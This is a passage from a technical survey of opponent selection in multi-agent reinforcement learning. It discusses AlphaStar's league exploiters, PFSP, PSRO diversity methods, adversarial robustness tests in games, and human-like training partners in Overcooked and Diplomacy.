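Vinyals and colleagues describe PFSP's usual weighting as a rough way to improve an agent's worst result rather than its average. In a league of 900 players, for example, a learner might beat 899 of them 90% of the time and lose to one exploiter 70% of the time. Even sampling gives the exploiter 0.1% of games, so the learner can mostly ignore it. PFSP with p = 2 gives it about 5%. The weighting is a heuristic, though, and Robinson's proof that fictitious play converges doesn't cover it, because the proof assumes every past choice has equal weight.

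PFSP also selects only from players already in the pool. If none of them attacks from the air, the learner won't learn to defend against air attacks under any weighting, so the league needs exploiters too.

### Fragile specialists and bad players

A fragile specialist can have the same average win rate as a bad player, but unlike the bad player, it has a good result against at least one opponent that matters. Across AlphaStar's whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Each player in a cycle had to beat the next in at least 70% of games. The league saved more exploiters than main agents, which explains part of the gap, but newer main agents also beat older ones very consistently. A player that loses to everyone can't be part of a cycle, so many exploiters must have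 beaten some players decisively while losing just as decisively to others.

A specialist's usefulness also changes over time. Once the main agent has learned a defence, an exploiter that depended on one trick may be no more useful than any other weak player. PFSP then gives it few games but keeps it in the pool in case the main agent forgets the defence. Stronger players can lose their importance too. One player that joined the league on day 20 was part of the equilibrium mixture over all league players for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it.

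The system saved an exploiter when its time ran out, whether or not it had found a weakness, so some of the saved exploiters were probably just bad. This does little harm under PFSP, because failed exploiters get few games, but the computation used to train them is wasted. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents were exploiters, and each used as much hardware as a main agent.

### What the exploiters added

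DeepMind tested the parts of the league in shorter runs on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. Adding the exploiters gave these results:

| League | Main agent's test Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. The score is the expected result when each league plays its best mixture of agents, given that the other does the same.

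These gains are large, but neither column fully shows whether the main agent became harder to exploit. The Elo test pool included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so a main agent trained with league exploiters had already faced opponents of that kind. Relative population performance covers the exploiters as well as the main agent, so a league can score well because its exploiters win games, even if its main agent has the same weaknesses as before. A better test would train a new adversary against each frozen main agent.

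Another set of runs left out exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. Self-play reached a test Elo of 1519, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged only 46%. Playing only past versions raised that figure to about 70% with either even sampling or PFSP. PFSP produced a stronger agent, with an Elo of 1273 against 1143 for even sampling. Half self-play and half PFSP reached an Elo of 1540, also with a lowest win rate of about 70%. Measured by lowest win rate, playing past versions greatly reduces forgetting however they are chosen. The weighting matters more for playing strength.

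AlphaStar's ladder rating doesn't settle the question either, because the matches didn't directly measure whether opponents could exploit it through repeated play. DeepMind stopped one round of testing early because players had identified AlphaStar's anonymous account. In the final round, DeepMind used several accounts, partly to prevent this. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot weaknesses.

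Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, later found in the published games that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. DeepMind had checked robustness against a set of held-out strategies that included a cannon rush, and the main agents had improved against the set as a whole. Doing better against trained versions of such strategies evidently didn't guarantee a defence against people who used them.

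### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust, but the exploiters may instead have run out of time to find the remaining weaknesses. Researchers could check by giving the exploiters more help and seeing whether they start winning again.

Tencent's *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) ran into this problem because it had much less computing power than AlphaStar and generated games at about 1/73 of the speed. Training exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per round. With shorter rounds, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset, and they fell further behind as training continued. In repeated attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks,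 and the whole league used very few kinds of units.

Han and colleagues tried three changes:

- **Specific exploiters** start from a policy that imitates people using a particular unit or strategy, such as attacking with workers at the start of the game. This leaves them less to discover.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** start each round from the past exploiter with the best record against the main agent. They become strong, but they can flood the league with near-copies of one strategy. In trials this caused abrupt changes in the main agent's estimates of its chances.
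- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from an earlier exploiter that now wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, they choose the one closest to 50%. If none does, they start again from the imitation policy.

The adaptive version is a compromise between a full reset, which encourages new strategies but discards skill, and continuing from a past exploiter, which keeps skill but discourages new strategies. An exploiter that wins 40% of games has found a weakness but can't yet exploit it reliably, so it is a sensible starting point for more training.

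In week-long comparisons on the same hardware, the new exploiters used a wider range of units, and the main agents trained with them were stronger than those from a small copy of AlphaStar's league. The league as a whole was only slightly stronger. The full system, which trained for 57 days and included other improvements, won 35 of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster players, but each player had at most 13 games to look for a weakness.

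### Goal-conditioned exploiters

Huang and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaStar and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that the exploiters had too many possible strategies to search. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives an exploiter a build order from human games as its goal until its next reset.

One kind of exploiter gets a build order with which the main agent already wins often. It starts as a copy of the main agent and refines details such as unit control in battle. Another kind starts from the imitation policy and gets a build order that the main agent carries out poorly. Its reward encourages it to follow the build order in sequence, because earlier agents had collected reward by making the common units and skipping the crucial ones. This second kind is off-meta by design, since it practises strategies that the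 main agent has neglected.

ROA-Star also trains agents to infer what the opponent is building from the little they can see, and rewards them for scouting. Huang and colleagues tested the changes separately for five days on equal hardware. They measured each main agent's worst win rate against the main agents from the other runs:

| Training | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's method | 6% |
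| Exploiters with randomly chosen build orders | 12% |
| Goal-conditioned exploiters | 21% |
| AlphaStar's exploiters, with opponent inference | 19% |
| Goal-conditioned exploiters, with opponent inference | 50% |

Improving the exploiters helped about as much as learning to recognise what an opponent was doing, and combining the two did far better than either change alone. This is plausibly because a main agent can't use a defence against a rare strategy unless it notices the strategy in time, and it has little reason to learn to notice a strategy it never meets.

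After ten days, the AlphaStar version won an average of 70% of its games against players from both leagues, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's figures were 84% and 44%. This is good evidence that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses, at least in a version trained with less computing power than the original.

ROA-Star also faced the repeated play that AlphaStar had avoided. After 50 days of training, it played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were encouraged to look for weaknesses. It won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. But ROA-Star was ahead early in every series, and its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. It won the opening best-of-five match against each of them, so in the rest of each drawn series it won seven games and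 lost at least eight. Twenty games may not have been enough to show how much more the professionals could improve against it.

### Using the victim's own judgement

A different way to speed up exploiters is to let them see how the victim rates its own position. In many games an exploiter only learns at the end whether it has won, and so can't easily tell which of its moves helped. The frozen victim, however, already has a network that estimates its future score from each position. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add this estimate to the exploiter's reward:

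reward = r − αγ max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the game's own reward and s′ is the position after the exploiter's move. Q(s′, a) is the victim's estimate of its future score if it takes action a, and the maximum is over all its actions. The constant γ discounts future rewards, and α sets the weight of the estimate. The added term is omitted when the game ends. An exploiter therefore gets an immediate reward for moves that lower the victim's estimate of its future score.

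Bairamian and colleagues tested this in *For Honor*, a commercial game of armed duels, with a league of one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter succeeded when it beat the frozen main agent in 85% of duels. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Training with extra rewards for landing or avoiding hits produced at most nine, and ordinary exploiter training produced fewer. The main agent from the best run with the new method beat the best main agents from the other leagues in 66% to 80% of duels. These head-to-head results between selected agents show that it was stronger, but only indirectly suggest that it was less exploitable.

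The method may help least in positions that the victim misjudges, which is where an exploiter is most needed. If the victim wrongly rates an unusual position as winning for itself, its estimate will steer the exploiter away from that position. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues tried an exploiter that relied entirely on the estimates of an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. It failed to learn and scored about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. They therefore give the victim's estimate only a small weight, 0.01 in *For Honor*, so that the real result can still correct it.

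Game companies also use exploiters without putting them in a league. Playtesters at Electronic Arts look for easy ways to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in its ice hockey games. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) automated this search for a development version of NHL 26. Standard reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way to score, so they trained a population of attackers to find different ones. In one experiment, the attackers found six, similar to those playtesters had found in sessions lasting hours. Six different exploiters should also be more useful as training opponents than six copies of the best one.

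### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PFSP, but often without AlphaStar's full set of exploiters. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) dropped league exploiters to save computation. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a small league for the bluffing card game Coup, with a new main exploiter trained each time a copy of the main agent is saved. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the learner practises against scripted programs and against opponents chosen by PFSP from its own past versions and one strong existing agent. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies PFSP to drones that chase another drone.

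The racing agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against past versions of itself 75% of the time and against 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of the fixed policies had learned only to drive fast laps and ignored other racers. The other 16 came from different stages of a separate training run. The pool is varied, but none of these opponents specialises in beating the learner.

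PFSP over past versions may not be enough on its own. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four training methods on a simple fighting game, with five runs of each, and then trained new adversaries against every finished agent. PFSP agents beat all the others on average head to head, but they weren't significantly less exploitable than agents trained by ordinary self-play with PPO. The moving-average method of Maidment and colleagues, which had worked well in smaller games, also beat the PPO agents head to head but was exploited most consistently. McDonald and colleagues caution that they tuned the methods only lightly. Their league also had no exploiters, so the result is only weak evidence about whether exploiters would have helped.

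Training against exploiters doesn't guarantee a robust agent either. In the Street Fighter tests described in *Reinforcement Learning*, league training made agents somewhat more robust than simpler methods did, but new adversaries still beat them.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of a learned exploiter with a fixed bad opponent, though its game isn't purely competitive. Six agents repeatedly choose whether to claim a resource or leave it. A lone claimer gets all of it. If several agents claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received least so far. Most of the agents try to share fairly, which lets a selfish agent take more than its share. Savcı measures this by dividing the selfish agent's share by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything.

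In Savcı's experiments, having an opponent that adapted mattered more than how the population was organised. One group of fair agents trained against an opponent that always claimed, and a newly trained selfish agent then got 1.9 to 2.2 times its fair share from them, depending on c. Against a group that had trained with learned exploiters, a newly trained selfish agent got only 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share. At the two lower levels of waste, training with one exploiter, four, or a growing league made no clear difference.

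But a simple opponent then did better than the learned exploiters. Savcı tested the league-trained group against an agent that always claimed, and the agent got between 1.3 and 3.9 times its fair share, with the highest figure where contested claims wasted the most. The learned exploiters had found that the group punished claims, so they held back until near the end, when there was little time left for punishment. The agent that always claimed ignored the punishment and got more than they did. A learned exploiter is only an approximate best response, and these had missed a strategy that can be described in one line. It would therefore make sense to include a few crude, stubborn opponents alongside the exploiters, even though crude opponents are a poor substitute for learned ones.

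## Third view: cover many ways of playing, including poor ones

Savcı's experiments showed that an exploiter finds only the weaknesses its own learning algorithm can reach. Supporters of the third view conclude that nobody can know in advance which opponent will matter. They want a population that spans the range of possible play, so that any later opponent resembles one the agent has already played. A low-rated agent may be worth including because no strong agent plays the way it does.

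### The hall of fame and opponent sampling

The idea is older than deep learning. In competitive coevolution, a method popular in the 1990s, programs evolve by mutation and selection, and each program's fitness depends on its results against other evolving programs. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) treat this and self-play as the same method, and both can cycle through the same strategies. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew addressed this problem with a "hall of fame" in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). They saved the best program of every generation and tested new programs against a sample of these as well as against current opponents, so losing the ability to beat earlier champions lowered a program's fitness.

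Rosin and Belew also divided one point among all the programs that beat the same opponent, so a win that no other program managed was worth more. In the four-agent example, only D beats A, so D gets a full point. If any win rate above 50% counts as a win, A scores 1.5, B and D score 1 each, and C scores 0.5, which moves D from last place to a tie for second.

A hall of fame contains only former champions, so its oldest members are weak by later standards but were never deliberately bad. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested how far back to go. Their simulated robots wrestled in a ring, and each tried to knock the other over or push it out. Some had a humanoid body and others a four-legged "ant" body. Four agents with each body trained against different stretches of their own history and then played one another:

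| Training opponents | Humanoid's win rate | Ant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Last fifth of past versions | 40% | 36% |
| Last half of past versions | 63% | 36% |
| All past versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against the earliest versions of the opponent helped the ant but not the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a good opponent, while a random humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. If so, a poor opponent is useful only when it lasts long enough to challenge the agent being trained. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from four agents per body, and the win rates measure strength rather than exploitability.

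A pool can include opponents with different playing styles as well as opponents saved at different points in training. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained robot-arm agents against up to 25 frozen opponents. One pool started with a baseline program and eight checkpoints each of a balanced, an aggressive and a defensive agent. The defensive agent got no reward for scoring, so it rarely had reason to attack, but it gave the learner practice at scoring against a strong defence.

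Orsula also trained an agent against the baseline program alone. This agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, while an agent trained by self-play with a pool beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. When the two agents met, the one trained only against the baseline lost by 14.3 goals to 0.7. It had clearly overfitted to one opponent, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied styles from the effect of having more opponents.

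### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) make a geometric argument about which opponents an agent needs. They picture a game's strategies stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing how many strategies there beat one another in cycles. They argue that the games people like to play are shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of middling skill have many styles that counter one another. The top is narrow because results there depend more on skill than on style.

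"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist in any game where players can pass enough information through their moves before the result is settled. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal an identity number. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play accordingly. Opening moves that can carry *n* bits allow 2ⁿ such strategies, and the table can contain any pattern of results, including one cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 of these strategies, and Go at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows how complicated the middle of the spinning top can be, but not how often an agent will meet such cycles.

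Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape of a game by sorting agents into Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the agents that have positive probability in the game's Nash equilibrium. They remove those agents, compute the equilibrium of the rest to get the second cluster, and continue until no agents remain. In the four-agent example, A, B and D form the first cluster and C forms the second. Height on the spinning top depends on an agent's cluster rather than its average win rate, so D is at the top despite its low average.

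Training can guarantee progress to a higher cluster without weaker opponents from lower ones if the population contains one complete cluster and a new agent beats every member of it. Such an agent also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture. That mixture at least ties with every strategy in its own cluster and in all lower ones, so the new agent must belong to a higher cluster.

By this argument, a designer should keep a wide variety of agents near the learner's current level and can drop them once the population covers a higher level. In a simplified version, where every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it, a population that starts at a low level must be at least as large as the level with the most strategies. It can be smaller once it has climbed past that level. An agent that first learns by imitating skilled people, as AlphaStar did, starts at a higher level and needs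 less variety.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of population size in nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For most games, they built about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all experiments. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population size was enough.

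This is good evidence that a population needs some breadth, but using it as a rule for discarding agents is risky. Nobody can find the width of the widest level without searching the whole game, and a network can forget how to beat an opponent it used to beat. A high rating also doesn't prove that an agent is near the narrow top, since the superhuman Go programs that lose to amateur-level adversaries are part of a cycle too.

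### Policy-space response oracles

The spinning top gives a reason to cover many strategies, but not a way to find them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that did poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. It builds a population step by step:

1. Start with one policy per player, which acts uniformly at random.
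2. Play the policies against one another and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of each player's policies.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines what kind of training this is. Equal weights give fictitious play. Weights taken from the table's equilibrium give double oracle, an older algorithm. Double oracle is certain to reach equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if its best responses are exact, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first.

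Suppose double oracle starts with A in the four-agent example. The best response is D, which beats A 70% of the time, so the equilibrium between the two is to play only D. B and C are equally good responses to D, and if the algorithm picks B, the population contains every agent needed for the equilibrium. The algorithm finds D without using ratings. In a large game, however, reinforcement learning has to discover D in step 4, which can be as hard as training an exploiter.

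An equilibrium mixture may give little or no weight to most of the population. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such a mixture may not have learned how to act in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. So they give every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where γ is the share of exploration and K + 1 is the number of policies. With ten policies and γ at 10%, each one appears in at least 1% of games. This minimum also applies to the random policy from step 1, so some purely random play stays in training throughout.

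*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses a language model to write policies as code, describes a similar problem. The equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest counter-policy, so the next policy may beat that opponent but do badly against rarely chosen ones.

### Rewarding diversity

Even with minimum probabilities, PSRO can keep adding similar policies. Many variants therefore reward a new policy for being different. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) writes the general form as

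β = argmax [ u(β, σ) + λ · diversity(β) ]

Here u(β, σ) is the new policy's score against the opponent's mixture σ, and λ is the weight given to difference. When λ is positive, training may produce a policy that scores lower than the best response. Researchers who use this objective therefore accept some weakness to get variety, but they don't aim for weakness itself.

Researchers define diversity in two main ways. Behavioural diversity means acting differently, and response diversity means getting a different pattern of results against the population. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, two agents that walk to the rock square by different routes differ in behaviour but not in results. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines both kinds.

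Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wanted to exclude agents that merely lose in new ways. Their measure, effective diversity, is

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φᵢⱼ, 0)

where pᵢ is agent *i*'s weight in the equilibrium of the population, φᵢⱼ is its payoff against agent *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. A population of rock, paper and scissors has a diversity of one third. An agent with no equilibrium weight adds nothing, however unusual its play is, and a population with one dominant agent scores zero.

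Their training rule, rectified Nash, increases this quantity. Each agent with positive equilibrium weight trains against the agents it beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. The resulting agents join the population. In the four-agent example, a copy of A trains against B, a copy of B against D, and a copy of D against A, with some self-play. C neither trains nor serves as an opponent. The rule therefore keeps the lowest-rated agent and ignores C, which has a much higher average.

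Training against opponents the learner already beats is nearly the opposite of prioritised fictitious self-play, which mostly chooses opponents that beat the learner. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that training rock against paper would make it more like scissors and reduce the population's variety, while training it against scissors would make it a better rock. This approach makes sense for a population whose members can cover for one another, but an agent that has to play alone would keep its weaknesses.

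Balduzzi and colleagues tested their rule, rectified Nash, on a game related to Colonel Blotto and on Blotto itself, in which two players secretly divide coins among several areas and whoever wins more areas wins. Populations trained with rectified Nash beat those from PSRO with equilibrium or equal weights over a wide range of computation, and self-play generally did worst. These results compare populations head to head and don't measure exploitability. Both games are also highly cyclic, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto doesn't have the shape of a spinning top, because its clusters keep growing as skill increases. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that their rule can fail when every agent has its own narrow weakness, because the population then fills up with specialists whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

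### Does diversity lower exploitability?

Later work on PSRO often uses population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's members can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, a population containing only rock has a population exploitability of 1. Adding paper lowers it to one third, because the best mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Adding scissors lowers it to zero. An extra member can never raise the figure, because the mixture can give it zero weight. By this measure, a useless agent uses computation but does no other harm.

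The figure also shows why variety alone isn't enough. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves that its diversity term always enlarges the population's "gamescape", the set of all result patterns that mixtures of its members can produce. But *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to equilibrium. For example, if a population consists of rock and paper, adding an agent that always forfeits creates new result patterns but leaves population exploitability at one third.

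The 2023 paper instead rewards new policies for enlarging the set of policies that mixtures of the population can produce. *Simulation-Free PSRO* also favours this approach and argues that it lowers population exploitability. However, a larger set only guarantees that population exploitability won't rise. Exploitability may not fall, since even the forfeiting agent would enlarge the set.

In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the 2023 diversity term by running PSRO with and without it on several games, using equal numbers of training steps. The largest game was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards to win prizes. The table gives estimated population exploitability for four ways of choosing the training mixture. AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics derive their weights from models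 of evolution.

| Training mixture | 19 million steps, without the term | 19 million steps, with it | 154 million steps, without the term | 154 million steps, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| AlphaRank | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The diversity term made populations more exploitable early in training in all four cases. By the end it had helped in three, though the AlphaRank difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Rewarding diversity can therefore help in long training runs, but in shorter ones it uses up training needed for learning to play well.

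Zhang and colleagues did much better by choosing agents for their effect on the population's exploitability. Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the population, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the policy it trained to attack the resulting population. On 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.05 with the same number of steps, including those spent on selection.

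In smaller games, Zhang and colleagues tested changes to the method. The two that hurt results most were picking at random from the same kind of varied candidates and generating only one candidate, so the method needed both selection and variety. Adding a diversity term to the candidates' training improved results overall, but the gain was large only in Leduc poker.

These are the best recent measurements of the third view's central claim, and they support a modest version of it, that a varied set of candidates is useful if something then picks out the ones that fill a gap. However, Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other population methods, so well-tuned self-play may still be better.

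### Czempin and Gleave's population experiment

Low population exploitability means that some mixture of agents is hard to exploit, but any single agent may still be easy to exploit. Czempin and Gleave tested whether a varied population makes one agent more robust. They trained a main agent against *n* opponents, alternating between training the opponents and the main agent. They then froze the main agent and attacked it with new adversaries, using the method Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each setting had five main agents, each attacked by three adversaries.

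In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a light beam. The experiments trained agents with 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Adversaries generally needed more training to beat agents from larger populations. They needed almost twice as many steps to learn to beat agents trained with 80 opponents as to learn to beat self-play agents. Adding opponents helped less as the population grew, and the results were noisy.

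Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so a population of 80 used about 80 times as much computation as self-play. The defender used about 2 billion steps in total, while the number of steps an adversary needed rose from under 15 million to under 30 million.

Training against a population delayed successful attacks but didn't prevent them. Adversaries that kept training, for up to 50 million steps, still beat the population-trained agents on average. Their results against self-play agents got worse late in training, so by the end self-play agents looked more robust than population-trained ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against self-play agents is less stable.

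The other game, Simple Push, needed far fewer opponents. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Adversaries succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless signals. Training the aggressor against two opponents made it clearly more robust than self-play did, and using 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave think the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game has, and Simple Push has only a few.

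The experiment tested variety among competent opponents, so it provides little evidence about bad ones. Within each population, the opponents had the same design and the same goal of winning, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting networks. Deliberately weak or erratic opponents might have helped more or less.

### The cost of useless opponents

The main objection to the third view is that most of the agents it would add teach the learner nothing. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that there are far more ways to play badly than to play well. Czarnecki and colleagues also expect that making agents lose to some opponents, in the hope of covering the cycles, will usually fail, because there are "just too many ways in which one can lose" without helping the agents that train against the loser.

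Under Elo's assumptions, an outclassed opponent contributes little to learning. A small improvement in skill raises the chance of winning in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance. This is 0.25 against an equal opponent and about 0.01 against one that the learner beats 99% of the time, so the learning signal from the weaker opponent is about 25 times weaker. Garnelo and colleagues also prove that when skill is all that matters, improving against one opponent never makes an agent worse against another. In that case, training against a weak opponent builds the same skill as training against a strong one, but more slowly.

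Supporters can reply that the model's assumptions exclude the agents they care about. D's value comes from a cycle, and in a game with cycles, different opponents teach different lessons. Balduzzi and colleagues add that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully seen yet. In a population of only rock and paper, rock looks useless, but it becomes essential once someone plays scissors. A designer who removes every apparently useless agent assumes that no later opponent will make one of them useful.

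That reply justifies keeping some weak agents, but not training large numbers of them. Prioritised fictitious self-play can keep an existing frozen checkpoint in the pool with little extra computation. A new opponent has to be useful enough to justify training it, and training opponents used most of Czempin and Gleave's extra computation. They argue that this extra computation is often acceptable, because an attacker may have limited access to the agent and because more self-play usually does little once an agent has converged. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if each were as different as possible from the rest. The Goofspiel results suggest instead choosing opponents by how much they lower exploitability.

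Exploitability can't be used this way in cooperative games, where a weak partner is someone to work with rather than a possible threat. Coverage matters in these games because the agent doesn't know how skilled its partner will be, so a method called Fictitious Co-Play trains agents with partners saved at several skill levels.

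## Fourth view: make training partners behave like people

Supporters of the fourth view want training partners to make the mistakes people make, about as often as people make them. Fictitious Co-Play varies partners' skill by including half-trained networks, but their mistakes differ from those of people, who react late, stick to habits, leave out details and lose patience.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to explain why human-like training partners matter for cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. Whether that move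 is worth the risk depends on how often partners make the mistake, which can only be learned from data about people.

### Behavioural cloning in Overcooked

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to build a human-like partner. Researchers record people playing and train a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. The training doesn't use the score or reward winning.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchens posed different problems. In a cramped one, the cooks kept getting in each other's way, and in another, neither cook could make and serve a soup alone.

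The researchers recorded pairs of people and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split each set in two and trained a clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person during testing. The agent began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the training clone. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

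Agents from self-play and population-based training both scored very well with their own copies but struggled with the test clone. Population-based training replaces the worst agents with mutated copies of the best. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it also did better with a person than two people did together.

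The agents' behaviour suggests why. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from meeting more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained this way had the same trouble with people. But the study didn't include a partner that was as random as the clone without being human-like, so its results don't rule this out.

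### Human-regularised self-play in Diplomacy

Clones are often worse players than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of Maia, a family of chess programs trained to predict human moves. The strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play below that level except in very fast games. Clones of weaker players can instead outplay the originals, because averaging over many people removes each person's odd mistakes. An agent that trains only with clones may therefore prepare for blunders that people seldom make.

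Jacob and colleagues let the simulated player look for better moves but penalise it for departing from the clone. Player *i* maximises

Uᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π) − λ KL(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected score, τᵢ is the policy that imitates people, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The magnet in regularised self-play works the same way, but here the magnet is a model of people.

For a single decision where move *a* has a known value Q(a), the best policy plays *a* in proportion to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose the clone plays the best move 20% of the time, a common mistake 70% of the time and a serious blunder 10% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mistake costs 0.02 and the blunder costs 0.3. These invented numbers show how the policy changes with λ:

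| λ | Best move | Common mistake | Serious blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the clone itself) | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At λ = 0.1, the simulated player almost never blunders but still makes the small mistake that most people make. It plays more like a competent person than either the clone or a perfect player does. Lowering λ further makes it maximize reward alone.

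Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this range of behaviour to make a whole population. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, but they need allies to do well. They all move at once and may support one another's units, though they can't talk in the no-press version. An earlier self-play program, DORA, had become superhuman at a two-player version without any human data, but it played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

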